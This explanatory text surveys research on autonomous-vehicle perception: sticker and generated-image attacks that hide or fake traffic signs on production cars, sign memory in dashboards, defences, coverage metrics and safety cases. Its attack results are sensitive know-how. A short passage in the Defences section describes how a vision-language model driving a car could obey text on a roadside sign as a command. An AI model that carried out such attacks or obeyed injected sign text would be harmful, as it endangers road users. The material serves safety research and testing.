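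The team tested three methods of hiding a sign from a detector. The first was the sticker attack that Eykholt and colleagues had developed for YOLO v2. The second came from *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which had tested its patterns on a real stop sign with YOLO v3 and Faster R-CNN. The third, published by Jia and colleagues in 2022, had reportedly worked on one unidentified production car. None of the three groups had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with their advice. On the models used in the original papers, the rebuilt attacks succeeded in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of frames respectively, compared with the published 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%. Poor copies are therefore unlikely to explain the failures on the cars, at least for the second and third methods.

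The team computed each attack on two stand-in models, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested all 30 combinations of five car-and-sign pairs, three attacks and two stand-in models. For each combination, they drove towards the sign three times, starting about 50 metres away, and watched the dashboard. The attack succeeded if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it, before passing a stop sign or just after passing a speed limit sign. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run.

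| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Combinations that hid the sign from a car |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 1 of 10 (car 2, stop sign, computed on Faster R-CNN) |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 46.1% | 1 of 10 (car 2, stop sign, computed on YOLO v5) |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |
| All three | 51.6% (average) | 2 of 30 (6.67%) |

The drop from 51.6% to 6.67% is partly due to a change in how success was measured. The original papers reported success per frame on academic models, whereas Wang and colleagues measured it per drive past a sign. The published figures also did not rank the attacks correctly, since the method with the highest transfer rate never worked on any of the cars and the one with the lowest worked every time in one combination.

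The overall average is also a poor guide to the risk for any particular car. Only two of the four cars recognise stop signs, and one of them, car 2, missed the altered sign in all six drives with the two successful patterns. An attacker who knew this would use those patterns and ignore the other 28 combinations. Wang and colleagues reported the problem to the manufacturer but could not determine why car 2 was vulnerable or why it still recognised altered speed limit signs. They suggest that the car may use an older model, or that its developers may have tuned it to avoid false alarms.

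Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. The zero-failure formula behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 63% for the true success rate of an attack that failed all three times, and a lower limit of 37% for one that worked all three times. Wang and colleagues doubt that a few more runs would change the results, because the software gets many chances to recognise the sign during each drive. They estimate that 30 runs per combination would take at least ten hours, during which the light would change too much for a fair comparison.

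They also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This seems too high, because it includes every such car sold by all five brands, although the team tested only one model from each of four of them. A brand may use different cameras and software in different models.

The team drove only at 5 mph, the speed limit on the roof, and on sunny afternoons between 1 and 4 pm, so the tests don't cover rain, dusk or normal road speeds. They also recorded only what appeared on the dashboard, not whether a car braked. When the driver does the braking, a missing symbol matters only if the driver relies on it. An automated driving system might use other information besides the camera to decide whether to stop.

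### Signs that stay in memory

During the tests, the dashboards did not simply show what the camera was seeing. A new speed limit appeared only as the car passed the sign, where the limit starts to apply. In car 2, a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed it. The software apparently stored each sign's type and location, a design that Wang and colleagues call spatial memorization.

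To test this, they parked each car and held up a sign by the roadside ahead for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the place where it had been. Cars 2, 3 and 4 kept the sign in memory in every trial, even after 60 seconds. As the car passed the empty spot, the speed limit appeared on the display or the stop sign disappeared from it. Car 1 lost the stop sign in every trial, even after 20 seconds. An ordinary tracker typically keeps an object for no more than about three seconds after the last detection.

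Uber's software in Tempe had the opposite weakness, because it discarded an object's history whenever it reclassified the object. A long memory for signs makes a real sign harder to hide, since one second of correct detection anywhere on the approach can be enough for the car to store it. It also makes a sign easier to fake, because the car may store a false detection that lasts only a second.

Wang and colleagues think this memory is probably a major reason why so few attacks worked, but their results suggest that it cannot be the only one. All six attacks on car 1 failed even though it showed no such memory, and the only car that any attack fooled, car 2, did have it. Differences between the cars' detectors must therefore explain some of the results.

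### From frames to the whole approach

Papers on these attacks usually report the average share of frames in which the attack works. To account for memory, Wang and colleagues divide the approach to the sign into *n* segments of equal length and measure the success rate in each one. They call these rates *f*₁ to *f*ₙ for hiding a sign and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ for faking one. Their measures of success for the whole system are

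SysHA = (*f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₙ)ᵏ for hiding, and

SysAA = 1 − [(1 − *g*₁) × (1 − *g*₂) × … × (1 − *g*ₙ)]ᵏ for faking.

The exponent *k* is the number of chances the car has to store a sign within each segment. It equals *d*/(*nvt*), where *d* is the distance at which the detector normally first detects the sign, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the shortest detection time that leads to storage. Hiding a sign requires success at every chance, so the formula multiplies the success rates. Faking a sign fails only if the attack fails at every chance, so the formula multiplies the failure rates and subtracts the product from 1.

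Suppose there are five segments with one chance in each (*k* = 1), and the attack has the same success rate in all of them. An attack that hides the sign 90% of the time in each segment succeeds overall with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. An attack that fakes a sign only 10% of the time in each segment succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

| Success rate in each segment | Hiding succeeds overall | Faking succeeds overall |
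|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | 99.999% |

A paper that reported the average over frames would give the same figure for hiding and faking in each row, even though the true difference between them at 50% would be almost 94 percentage points.

These calculations assume that the segments are independent, which is doubtful because the sign, the car and the light stay the same throughout the approach. If an attack that worked in one segment always worked in the other four, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate per segment would also succeed 90% of the time overall, and a faking attack with a 10% rate would succeed 10% of the time. Real attacks probably fall somewhere between full independence and this case. On the roof, each combination of car and pattern either worked in all three drives or in none, which suggests that the outcome depended more on the combination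 than on chance.

If a car needs one second to store a sign and can see it from 30 metres away, it has about two chances to store it at 35 mph but more than 13 at 5 mph. By the formula, an attack with a 90% probability of hiding the sign each time would succeed in about 82% of approaches at 35 mph and 24% at 5 mph. Some of the attacks that failed in the low-speed tests on cars with this kind of memory might therefore work better at normal speeds.

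Wang and colleagues applied their measure to the three hiding attacks, using printed signs they filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over storage times of up to one second. The table compares the usual average over frames with the new measure, for the model on which each attack was computed and for six other detectors.

| Attack | Own model: frames | Own model: SysHA | Other detectors: frames | Other detectors: SysHA |
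|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

The stickers made by Eykholt and colleagues show how an average success rate can mislead. On the researchers' own model, the stickers hid the sign in at least 99.9% of frames from beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. A car that retains its detections for a long time would almost certainly recognise the sign at that closer range.

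The new measure can also reverse the ranking of two attacks. On its own model, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* worked in about three times as many frames as the faking attack from the same paper. Yet the faking attack's SysAA was 87.6%, almost twice the hiding attack's SysHA of 45.1%. The gap was wider on the six other detectors, where the faking attack scored 64.2% and the hiding attack 12.4%.

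### Pictures that cars take for signs

Wang and colleagues did not try fake signs on their cars, so they could assess them only with the formula. A team with some of the same members later tested fake signs on two production cars (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*). They used an image generator to make pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but that detectors mistake for road signs. The pictures were meant to pass for a 5 km/h speed limit sign and, on one of the cars, also a "Children Crossing" sign.

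The researchers drove past each picture ten times on a sunny afternoon, with it either straight ahead or off to the side. After each run, they moved the car away to clear its memory, so that a sign stored on one run would not count again on the next. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of runs. The theory of spatial memorization predicts this, but the pictures were also much better at fooling academic detectors than earlier fakes, so memory may explain only part of the result.

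In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that a picture designed to pass for a stop sign contained a real one, compared with 90% for an actual stop sign. Only 41% thought they might see the picture in daily life, so many people would probably find it odd even if they did not recognise it as an attack.

Ma and colleagues tested braking in a simulator, not on the production cars. The simulated car, run by an automated driving system, stopped for their fake stop sign in all ten runs. It never stopped for the older fakes, including the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*, because the detector recognised them only at close range, too late to affect the car's decision. SysAA counts a detection at any distance as a success, so it is a reasonable measure of what appears on a dashboard but can greatly overstate the effect on braking.

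### Defences

On a car with spatial memorization, a defence against a hiding attack needs to restore correct detection for only one short stretch of the approach, while a defence against a faked sign has to work along the whole approach. A map of known signs could help against both attacks, since it would include a hidden stop sign but not a fake one. However, of the 13 brands that Wang and colleagues found to offer sign recognition, 12 mention only cameras in their manuals and on their websites. A map could not have influenced the roof tests, because no map included the temporary signs.

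Most research on defences tries to make the recognition software itself harder to fool. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) compared ten methods on two standard collections of sign images, GTSRB (German signs) and LISA (American signs). They trained four types of classifier and tested them against stickers, shadows and patches of light.

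The paper's own method trains the classifier with written descriptions of signs, such as "octagonal red sign". It rewards the classifier for representing an image of a sign in a way that matches its description, on the theory that a few stickers will change a sign's shape and colour less than its fine detail. Developers remove the text component after training, so it doesn't slow the classifier down in the car. This method was the only one of the ten that improved the results for every classifier, attack and dataset.

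The other nine often raised accuracy against one attack but lowered it against another. Compressing the images, for example, raised one classifier's accuracy on signs with stickers by 8.7 percentage points but lowered its accuracy on shadowed signs by 11.8. Averaging predictions over several noisy copies of each image cut another classifier's accuracy on unaltered LISA signs by 71.8 points.

Even the best method left many errors. Its largest gain was 13.2 percentage points, on American signs under misleading light, where accuracy rose from 42.3% to 55.5%. On German signs under shadow, the largest gain was 12.5 points, from 61.4% to 73.9%. The gains against stickers were smaller, about 2 to 8 points.

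The paper also reports a test on a real 35 mph sign with paper stickers on it, photographed from four distances. The four classifiers labelled it correctly in 6 of the 16 cases with ordinary training and in 12 with the new method. The longest distance was only 4.6 metres, and all 16 cases involved the same sign.

These tests used classifiers, like the original experiments of 2017, so they do not show whether a detector would find the sign in a full camera frame. MohajerAnsari and colleagues also computed the attacks against two fixed models rather than the classifiers they were defending. An attacker who knew about the defence could design a pattern to defeat it, but the researchers leave testing this to future work. The test is worth running because, as Morgulis and colleagues note, an attack published in 2017 broke all the defences proposed until then.

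Vision-language models, which process images and text together, could create a different problem. MohajerAnsari and colleagues drew on them for their training method because they had found such models to be robust against altered signs. But if a vehicle uses one to decide how to drive, the model could treat the words on a roadside sign as a command, because it also takes instructions as text. This could happen even if the model read every sign correctly, so a test that counts misread signs would not reveal the weakness. A classifier trained with the method of MohajerAnsari and colleagues avoids this risk because the language model is not in the car and the classifier can only choose from a fixed list of signs.

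## Neuron coverage and scenario coverage as measures of testing

Driving four cars past altered signs, or replaying one crash, tests a detector in only a tiny fraction of the situations that may arise on the road. Engineers therefore want to measure how much they have tested. Test coverage is the share of a defined set that the tests have exercised, so its value as evidence depends on the choice of set. For learned detectors, researchers have proposed sets of network components, such as neurons, and sets of operating conditions, such as combinations of weather, light and road type.

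### From lines of code to neurons

In conventional software, testers often measure the share of code lines that run during testing. If the line that handles a rare case has never run, testers don't know whether it works, so a low score points to a gap. A learned detector has few lines dedicated to rare cases. Its program multiplies pixel values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and repeats this in each layer. It runs the same lines for an empty road as for a child behind a parked car, and only the numbers differ.

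Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, demonstrated this on 15 networks, three of which predicted steering angles from camera images. Ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to run 100% of the code for every network. The group proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines the outputs of the previous layer into a new output. It counts as covered if its output exceeds a threshold *t* for at least one test input. For a set of tests *T* and a network with the set of neurons *N*, neuron coverage is

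NC(*T*) = |{*n* ∈ *N* : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* ∈ *T*}| / |*N*|.

The neuron coverage formula in *DeepXplore* has "for all" inputs where it should apparently have "for at least one", since in the experiments a neuron counts as covered once any input activates it. With an activation threshold of *t* = 0.75, ten inputs ran all the code but covered between 2.5% and 3.9% of the neurons in the three driving networks.

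Neuron coverage percentages depend heavily on the activation threshold. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) measured the coverage of ordinary test images on eight networks. The average was 85.6% at a threshold of 0, 22.8% at 0.2, 4.8% at 0.5 and 1.2% at 0.75. Coverage also depends on what counts as a neuron. In a driving network based on the same Nvidia design, Pei and colleagues counted 1,560 neurons and Harel-Canada and colleagues counted 82,669, largely because Pei's group counted each image-scanning filter once, while Harel-Canada's group counted it again at every position in the image. A coverage figure therefore means little unless the tester reports both the threshold and how neurons were counted.

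### Tools that search for higher coverage

*DeepXplore* is also the name of a tool that generates tests. It needs several networks trained for the same task and starts from an image on which they agree. It then alters the image to increase the sum

Σ*ₖ*≠*ⱼ* *Fₖ*(*x*) − λ₁*Fⱼ*(*x*) + λ₂*fₙ*(*x*),

where *Fₖ*(*x*) is the confidence of network *k* in the original answer. The first two terms push one network, *j*, away from that answer while the others keep it. In the last term, *fₙ*(*x*) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these aims. To keep the images realistic, the tool may only make them lighter or darker, or add black rectangles that imitate dirt or an obstruction on the lens.

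When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the new image. The method cannot find errors that all the networks share. From 2,000 starting images, it found between 1,720 and 1,930 disagreements for each driving network. In one example, a slightly darker image made a network steer right, into a guardrail, when it should have steered left.

*DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tests one network at a time. It adds fog, rain, blur or other changes to a driving image and checks that the steering angle stays about the same. It reports an error if the squared deviation from the human driver's angle exceeds λ times the network's average squared error on unaltered images. A search also stacks several changes on one image and keeps the combinations that activate new neurons. The search raised neuron coverage from 46% to 88% in one network and from 25% to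 51% in another.

With λ = 5, the tool reported 6,339 errors in three steering networks that had placed well in a public competition. Tian and colleagues checked these errors by hand and judged 130 to be false alarms.

| Source of the altered images | Errors reported |
|---|---|
| Fog | 4,448 |
| Rain | 741 |
| Search guided by neuron coverage | 820 |
| Single simple changes, such as blur or brightness | 330 |

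Only 13% of the errors came from the coverage-guided search, while 65% came from fog in a single network. The guided search may still have been efficient, because it produced only 1,339 images. The totals also depend on the tolerance λ, since raising it from 1 to 10 reduced the number of fog errors from 9,018 to 2,801.

The altered images were also useful for training. After Tian and colleagues retrained one network with foggy and rainy images, its mean squared error in fog fell from 0.18 to 0.10. Developers can get this benefit without measuring coverage. Both groups tested networks that output a steering angle, so their results do not directly show how well the method finds missed detections.

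Neuron coverage would also make a poor rule for when to stop testing. *DeepXplore* reached 100% coverage of the driving networks in 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop, starting from 12 images. The 100% figure excludes the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate.

### Full coverage with an error left over

Tests can reach full coverage and still miss an error, as a made-up network with three neurons shows. The network decides whether part of an image contains a pedestrian, using two measurements between 0 and 1: *u*, how much of that part resembles an upright human outline, and *w*, how much of it resembles wheels. Neuron A outputs *u* − 0.2, or 0 if that is negative, and neuron B does the same with *w*. The output neuron computes A − B, and the network reports a pedestrian if the result is above 0.

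| Image | *u* | *w* | A | B | A − B | Network's report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | Pedestrian (correct) |
| Parked car | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.7 | No pedestrian (correct) |
| Pedestrian pushing a bicycle | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | No pedestrian (missed) |

With a threshold of 0, the first image activates neuron A and the output neuron, and the second activates neuron B. These two images therefore give 100% coverage, and the network answers correctly on both, but it misses the person with the bicycle in the third image. A tool guided by coverage would discard that image because it activates no new neuron.

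The fault lies in how strongly the detector weighs wheels against a human outline, and a tester cannot find it by checking whether each neuron has been active. Checking combinations of active neurons would not be enough either. A pedestrian with a small bicycle in the background might have *u* = 0.9 and *w* = 0.4, which activates both A and B and gives the correct answer, but the missed pedestrian activates the same two neurons. Real networks also have too many combinations to test, since 1,560 neurons that can each be active or inactive have 2¹⁵⁶⁰ possible combinations.

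A neuron coverage score of 100% means that every neuron exceeded the threshold at least once. The formula does not use the correct answers, so the score would be the same if every answer had been wrong.

### Whether coverage tracks faults

Neuron coverage could still be useful if test sets with higher coverage tended to reveal more faults. Early studies seemed to support this, but *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) attributes their results to how they searched for tests. The studies searched for adversarial inputs, which are common throughout the space that coverage measures divide up, and would probably have found many with or without high coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) re-examines another group's comparison, in which a method guided by coverage was less effective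 than one that followed the network's gradients towards errors.

Harel-Canada and colleagues ran the most extensive of these experiments. They took two standard adversarial attacks and added a term that spreads activity more evenly across neurons, which raises coverage. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for six image classifiers and two steering networks. They then correlated coverage with the share of images that made the network err, which gave 64 results, one for each combination of the eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds.

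Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (above 0.7), and both came from one network that reads handwritten digits. Thirty-three were negative. Neither steering network had a strong positive correlation at any threshold. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural, with a negative correlation in 44 of 64 results.

The experiment's design may explain part of this. The attack and the added coverage term compete for the same small changes to the pixels, so giving coverage more weight leaves less room for causing errors. The attacks' average success rate fell from 65% without the term to 35% at its highest setting. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using coverage as a goal when generating tests, which is also how Harel-Canada and colleagues present it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs, since all the faults came from adversarial attacks.

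Defenders of coverage replied with better measures. Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues (2020), in *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing*, take into account how important different parts of the network are. Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC) in 2023, arguing that a threshold throws away most of the information in a neuron's output. NLC measures how widely the outputs vary across the tests and how they vary together. For a layer with *m* neurons, it is

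NLC = (1/*m*²) Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* |cov(*nᵢ*, *nⱼ*)|,

and the score for the whole network is the sum over its layers. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, it outperformed the older measures.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, object that NLC lacks basic properties of a coverage measure. For a single neuron, it equals the variance of the outputs. Two tests with outputs of +10 and −10 give a score of 100. Adding two more tests, with outputs of +5 and −5, lowers it to 62.5, although the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In this example, it is 100 if the +5 and −5 tests come last, but 62.5 if they come first, because all four tests then count. In experiments on real networks, changing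 the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%.

NLC also has no upper limit, so a tester cannot tell from the score when to stop. Kim and colleagues still think it could be useful for comparing test sets or guiding the search for new tests.

They also dispute that a good coverage measure must track faults. A test set made up entirely of adversarial images may reveal many errors but leave ordinary driving untested, so they think it should score low on coverage. This weakens the case against neuron coverage, because a lack of correlation with attack success would not prove it useless. But it also means that a high coverage score cannot serve as evidence in a safety case that few faults remain.

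### Combinations of conditions

Scenario coverage measures what share of the possible operating conditions the tests include. If testers list ten conditions, such as weather, time of day, road surface and pedestrian clothing, and divide each into four values, they get 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, too many to stage on a test track.

Pairwise testing requires only that every pair of values from two different conditions appear together in at least one test. Ten conditions can be paired in 45 ways, each with 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs of values in total. Each test covers 45 of these, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and a few dozen well-chosen ones are enough. Most larger groups of values remain untested, as the table shows for a set of 30 tests.

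| Values that must occur together | Number of groups | Most that 30 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 720 | 100% |
| Three | 7,680 | 47% |
| Four | 53,760 | 12% |
| All ten | 1,048,576 | 0.003% |

Pairwise testing works well for faults that need only one or two conditions, but it can easily miss a fault that appears only when it is dark, the road is wet and the pedestrian is wearing black. The tests would include each pair of these conditions, but perhaps never all three together.

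A pair of values, such as fog and night, can count as covered after a single test. A detector that misses 20% of pedestrians in fog at night has an 80% chance of passing that test. Each value can also include very different conditions. "Fog" may mean visibility of 50 metres or 500, and a test at 500 metres would count for both. A score of 100% means that the tests included every pair of listed values at least once. If the detector also passed, it coped with those particular examples.

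The list itself is harder to check. Hoss and colleagues point out that testing generally remains incomplete without a full specification of what perception must handle. A condition that nobody thought to list does not lower the coverage score. For example, before Koopman's team discovered the problem with bright yellow clothing, a list that omitted clothing colour could have shown full coverage.

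Engineers might later add an eleventh condition with four values, only one of which occurred in the earlier tests. The number of pairs would rise from 720 to 880, and the old tests would cover 760 of them. Coverage would drop from 100% to 86%, although neither the detector nor the tests had changed. Any list of conditions can grow in this way, and full coverage of the current list is not evidence that it will stay the same.

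Recorded driving data can reveal missing conditions, but they contain few examples of several rare values occurring together. If three independent values each occur in 1% of encounters, all three occur together in one encounter in a million on average. A dataset of a million encounters would have a 37% chance of containing no such case.

The Good–Turing formula estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a kind not yet seen. It divides the number of kinds observed exactly once by the total number of observations. If 10,000 independent encounters include 40 kinds of road object that appear only once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. A car with 1,000 encounters a day would initially meet about four such objects daily. The formula does not identify these objects or predict whether the detector would recognise them.

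### Raising the fog until detection fails

Testers can increase fog step by step and record when detection first fails, rather than treating fog as one value on a list. Pettersen and Zhu (2026), in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this for four detectors, using 60 dashcam images and 40 everyday photographs. They used software to add seven effects to each image, raising each effect from 0 to 100% of its maximum strength in steps of 2.5%. The first failure was the lowest strength at which the detector changed the object's class or moved its box too far. The detector's score for each effect is the average of these strengths over all images.

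Faster R-CNN, the two-stage detector used in several of the stop sign experiments, had the highest average over the seven effects, 71.9%. A model from the Detectron2 software library had the lowest, 39.6%. Two generations of YOLO were almost equal overall, but the newer one was worse in snow and shadow.

| Effect | YOLOv5s: average first failure | YOLOv11s: average first failure |
|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 88.5% | 90.5% |
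| Fog | 59.0% | 61.1% |
| Sun flare | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Rain | 39.4% | 40.3% |
| Excess brightness | 24.0% | 25.0% |
| Shadow | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Snow | 19.3% | 15.1% |
| All seven | 43.0% | 43.5% |

Pettersen and Zhu suggest using such scores to set safe limits. Faster R-CNN failed at an average fog strength of 70%, so they consider it dangerous to rely on the detector above that level. However, an average is a poor safety limit because many images fail below it. If half the images failed at 45% and half at 95%, the average would also be 70%, but the detector would have failed on half the images before the fog reached that limit. The failure points in the experiment varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25.1 percentage points for Detectron2 in fog and more than 30 in two other cases. A safer limit would be the strength at which the first one or two per cent of images fail, but estimating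 it would take far more than 100 images.

The test also compares each detector's output with its output on the clear image, not with a human label, and considers only the object that the detector recognised best. If fog hid a pedestrian but left a nearby car visible, the test could record no failure. Faster R-CNN scored 100% for excess brightness, which means that its best detection survived the software's strongest setting in all 100 images, not that it detected everyone on the road.

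The percentages don't correspond to real weather. Nobody has matched 70% fog to a visibility in metres, and the darkened images leave out the car's headlights. In snow, the confidence of all four detectors dropped sharply at the first step and then partly recovered, which suggests that the software does not increase snow smoothly.

Pettersen and Zhu used the same test to check whether training on artificial weather helps. They examined detectors that a student racing team had trained to find traffic cones. The average first-failure score rose from 83.9% to 89.6% after the first round of extra training and did not improve with further rounds. The score for sun flare rose from 65% to 92.5%, but the score for snow fell from 72.4% to 69.7% at best, even though the training included snow.

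Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, link bad weather to what the car must do. The researchers, at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), ask whether a detector recognises a stop sign early enough for the car to stop comfortably. For a speed *s* in km/h, a reaction time *r* in seconds and a road friction coefficient *f*, they calculate the stopping distance in metres as

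*sr*/3.6 + *s*²/(250*f*).

At 30 mph (48.3 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, a car needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt (*f* = 0.75) and 51 metres on wet asphalt (*f* = 0.25). A detector that first recognises the sign at 40 metres would pass on the dry road and fail on the wet one, even if rain had no effect on the camera.

The group tested five detectors, mainly in simulation, and used recordings from a test vehicle as a check. Fog and a low sun reduced performance most, and covering part of the sign in bad weather reduced it further. Testing one effect at a time would miss this kind of interaction. To judge safety, the group averages the five detectors' confidence in the stop sign and requires the average to stay above a threshold until the car is within stopping distance. The average can stay high even when one detector fails completely. If four detectors have a confidence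 of 0.9 and the fifth misses the sign, the average is still 0.72, but a car that used only the fifth detector would not stop.

### Steering tests towards failures

A computer can also search for conditions in which a detector fails. In *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025) kept a car, truck or drone unchanged in a photograph and used an image generator to replace everything around it. At each step of generation, they adjusted the image to increase the detector's error. Of the resulting images, 6.58% made the detector miss the object, misclassify it or report something that was not there. Some failures persisted when the car's colour or the season changed.

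The 6.58% is not a failure rate for real roads, because the search favoured difficult scenes and the researchers did not correct for this. Rare-event simulation makes this correction through importance sampling. *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, from the Norwegian certification company DNV, describes three steps. Testers first fit a simple statistical model to early results to predict where the boundary between success and failure lies. They then run many tests in the risky region and some under ordinary conditions. Finally, they weight each result by its probability in real operation divided by its probability in the tests.

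Suppose dense fog at night accounts for one in 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, and a system fails in 20% of those encounters and in no others. Its failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one in 5,000 encounters. In 1,000 ordinary tests, it would have an 82% chance of showing no failures.

Now suppose the tester draws half of 1,000 tests from foggy nights and the other half from ordinary operation. About 500 tests will have fog at night, and about 100 of them will fail. The raw failure rate is 10%, which is 500 times too high. Fog at night has a probability of 0.001 in real operation and about 0.5 in the tests, so each failure receives a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. The corrected estimate is

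(100 × 0.002)/1,000 = 0.0002,

which matches the true rate. Ordinary testing would need about 500,000 encounters to produce 100 failures.

This efficiency depends on knowing which conditions make the system fail, so the low estimate is convincing only if the search has found nearly all of them. A test without fog has a weight of about 2, because encounters without fog are twice as common in operation as in the tests. A single unexpected failure in these tests would add 2/1,000 = 0.002 to the estimate, ten times as much as all the fog failures together. Even if none of the 500 tests without fog fails, the failure rate in those conditions could still be up to 0.6%, by the rule of three.

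The result also depends on how common the risky conditions are. If foggy nights made up one in 200 encounters instead of one in 1,000, the true failure rate would be five times higher. DNV accepts that the method's guarantees depend on the frequencies, the simulator and the statistical assumptions. DNV reports that the method gave tighter limits than ordinary random testing in two simulated cases, a car following another car and a drone that had to stay within a range of heights, but neither case tested an object detector.

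The method produces an upper limit on the failure rate with a stated confidence, such as 99.9%, rather than a coverage score. At 100% confidence the limit would be useless, because no finite number of random tests can completely rule out a higher failure rate.

### Estimating the errors that remain

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) combine information about the inside of a trained network with statistical testing to estimate how often the network will still misclassify an image after testing. Their example is obstacle detection on driverless freight trains, and they hope to apply the method to aircraft that taxi, take off and land automatically.

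One method starts with a mathematical analysis of the network, which divides all possible images into classes that the network processes in equivalent ways. Random tests are then used to estimate the remaining error probability, with an upper confidence limit. The classes help to show whether the tests have exercised the whole network. If the tests miss a class that contains 1% of the images in real operation, errors in that class could raise the total error rate by as much as one percentage point. Covering every class avoids this omission, but the estimate still applies only if the test images represent real operation.

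Peleska and colleagues also calculate what such an error rate means for the whole train. In their design, the train goes into a safe state unless three modules all classify the track as clear. They conclude that cameras alone could keep the rate of dangerous failures below one per 10 million hours for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

The calculation assumes that the modules fail independently. If each module misses one obstacle in 1,000, all three will miss the same obstacle one time in a billion. But if a tenth of each module's misses have a shared cause, such as fog, that makes all three fail together, all three will miss at least one obstacle in 10,000, which is 100,000 times the rate for independent failures.

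## SMIRK: a full safety case for a pedestrian detector

An error rate is evidence of safety only when an argument connects it to what the vehicle does. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents such an argument in full, and the software, images and test reports are also public. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs only in a driving simulator. A Swedish group from research institutes and engineering companies built it as a demonstration and warns against using it in a real vehicle. They believe theirs was the first completely open safety case for the machine-learned part of a driver assistance system. Readers can check the argument against the published numbers, and in a few places the two do not match.

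### The system and its small world

SMIRK uses a radar and one forward-facing camera. The radar finds objects ahead, and the software calculates the time to collision with each. If that time falls below four seconds, it passes the latest camera image to YOLOv5s, a small version of YOLO that the group trained to detect only pedestrians. If YOLOv5s detects one, a second learned program, the input check, compares the detection with the training data and can reject it as out-of-distribution. Simple rules then test whether the detection is physically plausible, for example whether the pedestrian is on the ground. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

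The input check runs only after the detector has reported a pedestrian. It can prevent needless braking, but it cannot catch a missed detection.

The operational design domain is driving at no more than 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands upright and either keeps still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues chose these ideal conditions so they could produce a complete safety case, which was still large.

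Scripts in the simulator generated all the images. Each of eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue went through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. Five geometric shapes stood in for objects that must not trigger the brakes. The group kept the figures used for training apart from those used for testing:

| Purpose | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Training and tuning | Two men and a woman in casual or business clothes | Cylinder |
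| Developers' own tests | A woman and a man in casual or business clothes | Sphere, cone |
| Independent verification | A woman in business clothes, a boy, a male road worker | Cube, pyramid |

The detector therefore learned what a pedestrian looks like from three adults.

### From hazard to number

At a workshop, the group identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who is then likely to die, although the driver can still brake. The second is ghost braking, where SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian. This can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. Relying on the driver to brake for a missed pedestrian assumes that the driver is attentive, and the Tempe crash showed how risky that assumption can be.

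The requirement for the whole system is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" became a requirement to identify the pedestrian whenever the time to collision is below four seconds. The "only if" became a requirement to reject input that does not resemble the training data. The group then set numerical limits:

- Within 80 metres, the detector must identify pedestrians with an accuracy of 93%.
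- Within 50 metres, it must miss no more than 7%.
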